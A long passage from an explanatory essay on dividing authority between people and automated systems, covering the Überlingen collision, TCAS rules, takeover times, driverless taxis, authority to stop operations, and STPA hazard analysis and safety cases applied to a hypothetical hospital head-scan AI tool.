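| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev starts down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
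| 0 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people on board die |

A co-pilot with no official duties on the flight sat behind the Tupolev's commander. He pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU also concludes that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

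The rules allowed this. International procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's manual gave the controller priority. A clear warning never to fly against a TCAS instruction was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews from an unambiguous American circular.

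The controller was also working with much less help than usual. He was alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched his radar to a fallback mode, and he didn't know that this turned off the visual conflict warning. That warning would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and TCAS would never have activated.

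### What the new rule changed

Either plan would have worked, so the case for giving TCAS priority has to rest on more than this accident. TCAS recalculates the time to the closest approach every second, while the Zurich radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds. TCAS also coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft and doesn't depend on an overworked controller. BFU writes that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

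The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, gave TCAS priority over the controller in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Japanese investigators had asked for the same change after two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in 2001. Under the current British rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict.

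The rule removes the ambiguity, but a pilot still has to carry out the instruction, usually with 15 to 35 seconds left before the closest approach, according to ICAO. The rule also makes an exception for cases where following TCAS would endanger the aircraft, and pilots need judgement to recognise them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls a timely response by the crew the most important factor in how well these systems perform.

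Crews often fail to follow TCAS instructions by every measure cited here, though how often evidently depends a lot on what counts as following one. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, describe a study of nine million flight hours in which crews followed only 38% of instructions. In another 58% of cases, they flew in the opposite direction or did not respond. Results were much better twelve seconds after the instruction, but crews were still flying almost a third incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, give results from two methods of assessment, and Airbus quotes 58.7% correct responses from an earlier edition.

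Most of these lapses end harmlessly. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, considers its study "not well placed" to show whether they make flying less safe. Some come close to repeating Überlingen. The journalist David Learmount describes a Boeing 767 whose crew climbed on a controller's instruction although TCAS had told them to descend. The other crew obeyed TCAS and climbed too, and the aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

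More training would probably help, but a lack of it can't explain most of the problem. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, only about 5% of pilots involved in such lapses reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The training may be too narrow, since it includes the less common instructions only about 30% of the time. As another remedy, Airbus sells a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre and can have the autopilot fly it.

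### Four rules for settling a disagreement

When a person and a machine disagree, a designer can give the final say to the person or the machine, let either stop the work but require both to agree to continue, or make authority depend on time and information. Each rule prevents some errors but allows others, as the numbers from the hospital with the head-scan tool show.

Suppose the hospital has to decide which patients to keep in for observation. Of 1,000 scans, 50 show bleeding. As before, the model flags 45 of those and 50 scans without bleeding. The radiologist also recognises 45 of the bleeds, and she mistakes 1% of the other scans for bleeds. If their mistakes are unrelated, the choice of rule has these effects (illustrative figures):

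| Who decides | Patients with a bleed sent home | Patients kept in needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 5 | 9.5 |
| The model | 5 | 50 |
| Either can keep a patient in | 0.5 | 59 |
| Both must agree to keep a patient in | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The third row is too optimistic, because a radiologist and a model tend to miss the same thin bleeds, but the ranking should still hold. Letting either the radiologist or the model keep a patient in is the safest rule for patients with bleeds, though it takes up more hospital beds.

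The table also shows why deciding whom to follow depends on the consequences of each mistake as well as on who is right more often. The radiologist is right about eleven times in twelve when the model flags a scan and she sees nothing, but only one time in three when she sees a bleed that the model didn't flag. Yet overruling her would be worse in the second case, because it could send a bleeding patient home to save one night in a hospital bed.

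If there is time, the hospital doesn't have to choose between them. A second radiologist could read just the scans on which they disagree, about 68 of the 1,000. A fixed rule about whose decision takes priority matters most when there is no time for a third opinion, as over Überlingen.

Letting the person override the machine protects against a machine that acts on false data, but it also allows confident human mistakes and doesn't help if the person is too slow or unconscious. Letting the machine override the person has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings of the angle of attack. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, and the captain's first pull on the stick had no effect. Australian investigators counted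 at least 119 injured people. Airbus had given the computers this priority to stop pilots from stalling, which is a much more common danger than this kind of computer error.

Allowing either the person or the machine to stop the operation works only where stopping is safe. A train can stand at a platform while the guard and the door controller disagree, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so its crew need a rule that determines which manoeuvre to make.

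TCAS now uses the fourth rule. According to the ACAS II Bulletin, the controller's clearance takes precedence until TCAS issues an instruction to manoeuvre. TCAS then has priority until the conflict is over, and the controller resumes responsibility after acknowledging the crew's report. This gives authority to whoever has the better information at each stage, but everyone has to know which stage applies. The controller often learns of the change only when a pilot reports it. At Überlingen the pilots' report came after 23 seconds, and the controller missed it because another aircraft was calling him at his second workstation. BFU recommended that aircraft automatically notify controllers when TCAS issues an instruction.

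### When the machine should take the controls

TCAS leaves the flying to people, apart from Airbus's function, but the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014 takes the controls itself. F-16 pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target or have fainted in a hard turn. The computer continually compares the path of a possible recovery with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control.

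In 2016 the Air Force released a cockpit recording of a student who had fainted during a training flight. His aircraft was diving faster than sound while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. The system's main purpose came last because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The computer therefore waits until a competent pilot would already have acted. If the pilot has not, it takes control, but a conscious pilot can still override it.

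It makes sense to let the computer override the pilot here because the pilot may be unable to act, there is no time to ask, the computer has a good map, and a needless pull-up does little harm at that height. The last reason did not apply to the automatic nose-down commands on the Qantas aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX, where a false activation was itself dangerous. Most of these reasons do not apply to the head-scan tool. The radiologist is able to act and usually has minutes to spare, so there is little reason for the model to overrule her.

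### How long it takes to take over

A person taking over from a machine needs time to understand the situation as well as to grasp the controls. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. By the time he returned, about a minute and a half later, his two co-pilots had stalled the aircraft and it was falling. He had less than three minutes to work out what was happening, and he didn't manage it before the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

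Researchers have measured takeovers mostly in driving simulators. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to a request or a hazard, for example by braking or steering. At 70 mph a car covers about 85 metres in that time. Drivers take longer to regain full control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at the same speed.

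Urgency also affects the result. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted faster than those with seven, but less well. A short takeover time may therefore reflect hurry and be a poor measure of readiness. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton removed the urgency and let 26 drivers take over when they felt able to, which took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Planning for the average driver would leave the slower ones without enough time.

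The United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over after a request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have missed that deadline, so the automatic stop is essential.

Engineers call such a stopped, stable state a minimal risk condition. A car that can always reach one by itself avoids the handover problem, because no driver has to be ready to take over. But the software has to identify correctly which state is safe. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling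 over is the right response to many collisions, but a person who knew she was under the car would have kept it still.

### Airliners with one pilot in the cockpit

EASA commissioned research on two plans to reduce the crews of large airliners. Under the first, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Later, under the second, a single pilot would fly the whole trip. More capable cockpits and support from the ground were supposed to make up for the missing pilot.

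The final report appeared on 18 June 2025, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. EASA concludes that, with current cockpits, researchers cannot sufficiently show that the first plan is as safe as flying with two pilots. It names five problem areas: detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as using the toilet.

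Sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, makes the handover problem worse. The Air France captain had two colleagues in the cockpit who could tell him what they had seen, but a pilot who wakes because the only other pilot has collapsed would have nobody to ask. Toilet breaks are also a problem. At Überlingen, the Boeing's co-pilot had left his seat to use the toilet 12 seconds before the first TCAS alert, and he wasn't back when TCAS told the captain to descend.

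The finding means that nobody has shown reduced crews to be safe enough, not that they are unsafe. This is hard to show because airliners with two pilots are already so safe. Suppose they have one fatal accident in five million flights. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Uber's test drives, reduced crews would need to complete about 15 million flights without a fatal accident before anyone could be 95% confident, from the record alone, that they were no less safe. EASA now wants to develop the new cockpit technology in aircraft that still have two pilots, which lets airlines collect evidence without first giving up the second pilot.

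### Taxis with nobody in the driver's seat

Driverless taxis face an easier comparison, with average human drivers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own calculation, they had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury, and about 80% fewer involving any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

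Waymo chose the comparison and has an interest in the result, but insurance claims support the same conclusion. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles driven by the cars and found two bodily injury claims, where it would have expected 26 from human drivers. The record is still too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, since American roads see only about one death per hundred million miles.

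These figures also reflect Waymo's operating decisions and remote staff, not just its cars. Waymo decides where the cars drive and when to suspend the service, and its remote staff help when a car needs guidance. The car sends a question, such as whether a road is closed, and a person answers or suggests a path, which the software can reject. The staff can't steer the car with a joystick. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. Nobody outside the company can tell how much worse its safety record would be without them.

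On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and cars stopped at junctions, blocking traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

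A small team can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose 70 people can answer 140 questions a minute, two each. If 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour, 50 questions arrive every minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask every three minutes, those cars alone send about 267 a minute, and the queue grows by more than 120 a minute (the question rates and the 800 are illustrative). Testing one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would not reveal this backlog.

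Waiting for confirmation was meant as a precaution, and it probably was one for a single car, but many waiting cars made the junctions harder for everyone to cross, including fire engines. Waymo said it had designed these checks when its fleet was smaller, and would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This change reduces the need for remote staff in the next power cut, but it also removes a human check where a wrong decision could injure somebody.

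### Who may stop, and what it costs them

The first people to see a danger often lack the authority to stop it. A controller at the German control centre in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft more than two minutes before they collided. He and his colleagues phoned Zurich eleven times but couldn't get through because technicians had disconnected the line. They could in theory have warned the crews directly on the emergency frequency, but they didn't consider it because the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller they couldn't reach.

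In Zurich, by contrast, the controller had authority over the technical work. As acting supervisor he could refuse to let technicians disconnect equipment, and he refused when one asked to switch off the telephones. A few minutes later a departing manager asked again and assured him that the line would be back in about 15 minutes, and he gave in. BFU notes that he had no training as a supervisor. His assistants couldn't control aircraft, and they avoided commenting on how controllers worked because some saw this as overstepping.

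Outsiders usually have even less power. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and asked the company to keep them away from schools while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo kept its cars running and recalled the software in December to correct the fault. Only the company or a regulator could take the cars off the road.

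People who have the authority to intervene don't always use it. Airlines set limits on speed, height and alignment for landing approaches, and crews that exceed them are supposed to climb away and try again. Either pilot can call for this. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research body, reported in 2017 that crews landed anyway after about 97% of approaches that exceeded the limits. Many pilots and managers considered the limits unrealistic, and nearly all of these landings ended well. This encourages the same drift as at NASA before *Challenger*.

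Deciding whether to stop involves much the same trade-off as deciding whether to send a scan to the radiologist, with the disruption of stopping in place of the demand on her time. If the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the disruption, people should stop whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1%. But at that threshold, 999 stops in 1,000 will turn out to have been unnecessary. An organisation that judges people by how often their stops proved necessary will therefore teach them to wait far too long. The person who stops also bears much of the burden, in complaints and lost time, while the harm would fall mostly on others. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this kind of choice when they advised that the security evaluation in June 2026 could continue.

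Delay can be very dangerous. When fire broke out on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the neighbouring Claymore platform kept pumping oil into their shared pipeline. Claymore's operations superintendent asked more than once to shut down production, but the manager held off for about an hour. The fire killed 167 people. We can't say how many an earlier shutdown would have saved, because gas from other pipelines did much of the damage.

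Organisations can protect workers' authority to stop by making stops less disruptive, as Toyota does on its assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, and stops only if the problem hasn't been solved by then. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, so workers can pull the cord when they merely suspect a problem. The aircraft carriers described earlier reduce the personal risk instead, by not punishing sailors for false alarms.

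People also need a way to carry on safely after they stop a system. If the hospital's radiologist switches off a faulty model at three in the morning, the scans still have to reach her in a sensible order, and somebody has to help her read them if the list gets too long. She should be able to switch the model off without waking a manager. If people only ask her the next day why the reports were late, she will probably leave it running next time.

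## How can the whole arrangement be analysed and tested?

A hospital can find out in advance whether its radiologist could switch off a faulty model at three in the morning. It can first analyse on paper how the arrangement could go wrong, then test the people and software together. One method for the analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT developed.

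Older methods of hazard analysis mostly start from parts that might fail and combine the probabilities of those failures. STPA starts from the harm and works back through everyone and everything that could have prevented it, because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps: naming the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, finding unsafe control actions, and tracing the scenarios that could lead to them.

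### Losses, hazards and controllers

For the hospital with the head-scan tool, the main loss is a patient dying or becoming disabled from a treatable bleed. One hazard is that a scan showing bleeding waits unread for more than an hour. "The model misses a bleed" would be a poor statement of the hazard because it names only one component and one cause. An analyst who started there could easily overlook the scans that never reach the model.

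Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that no scan showing bleeding may wait more than an hour. But nobody knows which scans show bleeding until someone reads them, so the limit has to cover every head scan. If the hospital's protocol sets a limit only for flagged scans, the analysts have already found a gap.

Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas suggest including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. A vendor's engineers don't control a hospital's rota, so they would probably treat staffing as outside the system, while the hospital's analysts would include it. The same method can therefore produce an analysis of a machine or of a whole service, depending on who uses it.

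The control structure maps the people, organisations and machines involved in control, from the regulator down to the machine being controlled. It shows what commands and constraints each passes down and what feedback comes back up. Each controller, whether a person or a program, has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the Mars Polar Lander to show how a wrong process model can destroy a spacecraft. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Vibration from the unfolding legs probably produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

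At the hospital, the control structure might look like this:

| Controller | What it can do | What information it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Restrict the tool or withdraw approval | Reports of serious incidents |
| Vendor | Update the model and change its threshold | Complaints and fault reports |
| Hospital managers | Set the rota, the protocol and targets | Weekly share of flagged scans read on time |
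| Radiologist | Read scans, reorder the list, switch off the tool | The scans, the list and telephone calls |
| Tool's software | Move scans up and down the list | The model's result for each scan |

Nobody above the radiologist learns how long unflagged scans wait. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the map is sometimes enough to expose such a flaw. They also warn that a line from managers to the radiologist means only that managers can give an instruction, not that anyone will follow it.

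### Four ways an action can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts go through the commands on the map and ask when each could lead to a hazard. When a flagged scan goes to the top of the list, for example, the software moves the unflagged scans down. That can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software leaves unflagged scans above a flagged scan that shows a large bleed |
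| Wrongly given | The software moves down a scan that the model has never analysed and that shows bleeding |
| Mistimed | The software moves down a scan with bleeding before the model has finished analysing it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software keeps a scan with bleeding below every new flagged scan, even after it has waited an hour |

Each entry has to describe the real circumstances that make the action unsafe. An analyst who wrote only "the software wrongly moves a scan down" would have nothing to investigate in the next step. Analysts keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not be used. The radiologist can move a scan back up by hand, but she might not do so when it is needed.

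### Following one scan down the list

The fourth step is to ask why an unsafe action might happen. One example is the last row of the table, where a scan showing bleeding stays near the bottom for more than an hour (the hospital figures are again illustrative).

The story could begin with the software update described earlier, in which the vendor lowers the model's threshold and flags rise from 95 to 197 per 1,000 scans. More scans now go ahead of the unflagged ones. The software sorts scans as its specification requires, but it doesn't factor in how long each one has waited.

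On a busy night, ten head scans arrive every hour. The radiologist can read twelve an hour if an assistant answers the telephone and eleven if she has to answer it herself. A standard formula for queues gives the average wait of an unflagged scan, in hours:

wait = u / (c × (1 − f) × (1 − u))

Here c is the number of scans she can read per hour, u is the share of her capacity that all scans take up, and f is the share that flagged scans take up. The formula assumes that scans arrive at random and that reading times vary a good deal.

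| Situation | Average wait of an unflagged scan | Flagged scans she starts within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal night, old threshold | 27 minutes | 95% |
| Normal night, new threshold | 30 minutes | 93% |
| No assistant, old threshold | 60 minutes | 93% |
| No assistant, new threshold | 66 minutes | 90% |

Losing the assistant matters much more than the update, because it cuts the radiologist's spare capacity from two scans an hour to one. The update adds three minutes on a normal night and seven on an understaffed one. If the hospital tested the update on a normal night, staff would probably see nothing to worry about.

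Suppose a manager sets a target that the radiologist must start 90% of flagged scans within fifteen minutes. The hospital meets this target even in the last row, so the weekly report doesn't show the manager the delay to unflagged scans or give any reason to pay for an assistant. The radiologist is best placed to correct the delay, but the target discourages her from moving an old unflagged scan up the list, because that would delay the flagged ones and count against her in the report.

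### Requirements and their owners

Analysts turn each finding into a requirement. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that helps with breast imaging, explains that they can write requirements in a form that engineers can test, such as a time limit or a compulsory confirmation. "Within 45 minutes" is testable, while "promptly" is not. Each requirement also needs an owner:

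| Finding | Requirement | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The software ignores waiting time | Any head scan unread after 45 minutes goes to the top | Vendor's product manager |
| The update doubled the flags | Nobody installs an update before recalculating the waits for an understaffed night | Hospital's IT lead |
| The radiologist answers the telephone alone | An assistant works every night shift, and a second radiologist comes in if the list grows too long | Head of radiology |
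| The target covers only flagged scans | The weekly report gives the longest wait of any head scan | Operations manager |

The owner of a requirement needs the authority and the money to meet it. If the finance director decides how many assistants the hospital employs, the head of radiology can't own the third requirement alone.

The software change can't solve the problem by itself, though it may look like the cheapest remedy. In the worst case above, scans wait about 55 minutes on average whatever order the radiologist reads them in, unless she picks out the quick ones. On such a night, most unflagged scans would reach the 45-minute limit and go to the top, so flagged scans would wait almost as long as the rest. To shorten the average wait, the hospital has to add reading time. The 45-minute rule is also a new control action, so the analysts have to go through the four types again.

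### Putting the organisation into the numbers

STPA considers worst cases and leaves out probabilities, so it doesn't show which finding most deserves the hospital's money. Engineers who want a number often describe risk as a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed standards and research on risk and found no formula with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation work together. They propose adding one:

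R = STA × {(scenario, likelihood, consequences), …}

Socio-technical alignment (STA) can take any value above 0, up to 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value above 1 increases it. STA depends on assessments of three things: the technology, including how clearly its developers explain its task and limits; the operators' competence and trust; and the organisation's safety culture and training. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1.

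Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will become flammable within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then consider adding a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. The usual formula would typically show a lower risk, because missed warnings become rarer. But Flehmig and colleagues point out that the operators also have more to understand and need to know what to do when the AI and its monitor disagree. Without new training and procedures, the additions could raise the risk. This warning is useful, and anyone who has to fill in a value for STA will at least have to consider it.

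However, STA can't yet be measured. Hospitals already use questionnaires that score safety culture, but no validated method converts such a score into a value for STA, and Flehmig and colleagues don't specify how to combine the three assessments. They offer no data and acknowledge that their example doesn't validate the factor. They also don't explain why the worst organisation can at most double the risk while the best can cut it to almost nothing.

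Even the multiplication is unclear, because Flehmig and colleagues say only that the sign "indicates interaction". Suppose STA is 1.5. If it multiplies the likelihood, a 70% chance of an accident becomes 105%, which is impossible. If it multiplies the consequences, the same explosion kills 50% more people because the operators were badly trained. If it multiplies both, the expected harm more than doubles.

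A single factor also changes every scenario in the same proportion, whereas understaffing at the hospital makes delayed reports much more likely but hardly affects the chance that a scanner breaks down. The factor may also count the same influence twice, because any estimate of how often operators miss a warning already depends on assumptions about their training. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the usual formula can include such influences indirectly, but they worry that analysts will neglect them.

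The hospital would do better to adjust the specific numbers that its organisation affects. It can use the queueing formula to adjust those for staffing, and the formulas for dependence between two checks to adjust those for the radiologist and the model. The results are rough too, but the hospital can compare a predicted wait with the times recorded on its reading list.

### Arguing that the service is safe

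Someone at the hospital has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the tool. In several British industries, companies present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after a fire at Windscale. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha disaster. The regulator sets goals, and the company must show how it meets them.

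BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A BIG argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, connects technical claims with social ones, and builds on established safety practice. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The second level is an argument about the whole system in its setting, including how many staff are available to support the AI. Arguments about the AI model come below that, so a good test score supports the conclusion only through a claim about the system.

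The hospital might claim that its doctors find bleeds in time to treat them. To support this, it could claim that the model flags at least 45 in 50 bleeds among the hospital's own patients, that the reading list marks every scan the model hasn't analysed, and that a radiologist and an assistant work every night. The claim about night staff is an assumption of use. The safety case can record who checks it against the hours people actually worked, rather than the planned rota, and what happens on a night when it is false.

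Habli and colleagues also mark places where a reader should ask how much confidence the evidence deserves, and link each to a separate argument. Accuracy is one example. In a case described in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025), a hospital requires an AUC of at least 0.85 and a test on 500 of its own CT scans. An AUC of 0.85 means that if we pick one scan with the disease and one without at random, the model gives the diseased one the higher score 85% of the time. It doesn't measure how long a diseased scan with a low score will wait. The test would also be small, since 500 scans from the head-scan hospital would include only about 25 bleeds. A model that found 23 of them could have a true detection rate from 74% to 99% (with 95% confidence).

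Assumptions about procedures also need checking. Habli and colleagues describe intensive-care nurses who must have a written prescription before they give an intravenous drug. In an emergency, a doctor may ask them to give the drug before the prescription is written. A safety case that assumed every infusion had a prescription first would be wrong, and an AI system that required one could delay urgent treatment.

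Safety cases can also become paperwork that does little for safety. A review highlighted this danger after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues reply that much of the benefit comes from the way of thinking behind a safety case, not from the document. That is plausible, but it makes the approach hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on the wrong mindset.

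### Testing the people who check

A safety case that relies on a human check needs evidence that the check works. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgement. An auditor can assess some of this from records. For example, if ten scans arrive every hour and the radiologist needs five and a half minutes to read each one, only five minutes of the hour are left for everything else, including working out why a flag looks wrong.

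The auditor could assess her authority by looking for occasions when a radiologist wanted to restrict the tool and finding out what happened next. If two years of records contain no such occasion, either the tool has been excellent or nobody felt free to object. A high approval rate is just as ambiguous, as it is among Claude Code users.

Seeded errors, like the fake weapons inserted into airport X-ray images, give clearer evidence. The hospital could take old scans with bleeds that the model missed, put them on the reading list under invented names, and count how many the radiologist finds. If she finds 14 of 20, her true rate could be from 46% to 88%, so the hospital would need closer to a hundred scans. At one a night, that takes more than three months. The software also has to reveal that a scan was seeded as soon as she reports it, so that nobody calls a neurosurgeon about it.

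Seeding changes the radiologist's performance as well as measuring it. She normally has five bleeds to find among 905 unflagged scans. Five seeded bleeds would double that number, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. She will therefore probably do better in the test than in her everyday work, which is also a reason to keep seeding afterwards. The hospital can seed only bleeds that somebody eventually found, so it learns nothing about the kinds that everyone overlooks.

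A drill tests what people do when something breaks. With another radiologist standing by, the hospital could switch off the model one evening and time how long anyone takes to notice and how long the on-call doctor takes to arrive. The staff shouldn't know the date, or the drill can't show whether they would notice. Before the Überlingen collision, a drill in Zurich with the telephone line disconnected would probably have revealed that controllers in Karlsruhe couldn't get through. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend both drills and seeded errors but report no results from either.

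Few AI organisations seem to undergo this kind of examination. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, agreed on priorities for AI safety research. They reported that audits of organisational safety are not common in AI, though they gave no count, and that some organisations using AI lack effective organisational safety measures. One question that interested them was whether a company that finds worrying behaviour in its model escalates the problem or plays it down. An auditor could also test this with a drill, by sending on-call staff an alert like the one that OpenAI's staff misjudged in June 2026.

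### Do these methods prevent accidents?

The results of an STPA depend heavily on who does it. An analyst has to know that the hospital has a second scanner before writing it into the table, even though every unsafe action may well fit one of the four types, which Leveson and Thomas say are provably complete. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor, as with most such techniques. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. Leveson and Thomas add that the steps overlap, so an analyst who confuses a command with feedback will usually come across the same problem later.

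The hospital could estimate how many scenarios its analysts have missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has then found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 30 are also half of all the scenarios, there are about 60 in total. Together the teams have found 50, so they have missed about ten. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the obscure ones.

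Critics also object to the cost of STPA. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to three AI systems. For an insulin-dosing system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. For AI image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. For a tool that warns of sepsis in premature babies, she relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper. The team was also adapting the method to AI, so a routine analysis might be quicker. Leveson and Thomas say STPA has proved much cheaper than traditional methods, but it could still be too expensive for a hospital with dozens of AI tools. Vendors could share their own analyses, though each hospital would still have to add details of its scanners, rota and targets.

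The evidence that STPA prevents accidents is thin. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. In some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA identified its cause. Those cases are better evidence than the number of scenarios found, because the results could be checked against a real accident. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and finding more scenarios prevents accidents only if someone acts on the right ones.

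Leveson points out in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that the alternatives to STPA have little support either. She writes that probabilistic risk analysis did poorly in the few scientific evaluations it has had, and that she knows of no evaluation of the risk matrix, a common grid that ranks hazards by likelihood and severity. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers the older methods, but it doesn't show that STPA works.

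Showing directly that any of these methods reduces accidents would take a very large trial. Suppose tools like the head-scan model contribute to one death a year in every hundred hospitals. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a method halves this rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 1,000 hospitals with the method and 1,000 without it for five years. They could learn something useful much sooner by randomly choosing which of a few dozen hospitals carry out an analysis, and comparing how long patients with unflagged bleeds wait and how many seeded errors the radiologists find.

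## Who should answer for safety when it is shared?

A patient can die even when the hospital has given every safety requirement an owner. Suppose the elderly man with the head injury dies because nobody read his scan in time. His family will ask who was responsible, which could mean several things.

When people say someone is responsible for safety, they might mean a duty to keep something safe, which exists whether or not anything goes wrong. The hospital's IT lead, for example, has a duty to connect new scanners to the model. They might also mean blame, the moral judgement that somebody should have acted differently, or legal liability, which allows a court or regulator to make someone pay or punish them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in 1968. He added that people also call something responsible when it merely caused an outcome, as a storm causes a shipwreck.

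One person can have any of these without the others. If the IT lead forgets the scanner and a colleague notices the next morning, the IT lead has neglected a duty but owes nobody compensation. An employer often has to pay for harm caused by a careless employee, even if the managers did nothing wrong. One can also interfere with another. Staff who expect blame for every mistake they report will report fewer, so the person with the duty to fix the problem may never hear of it.

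### Can a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as on its designers' instructions, so neither designers nor users can fully predict it.
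3. In some cases, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible for what the machine does.

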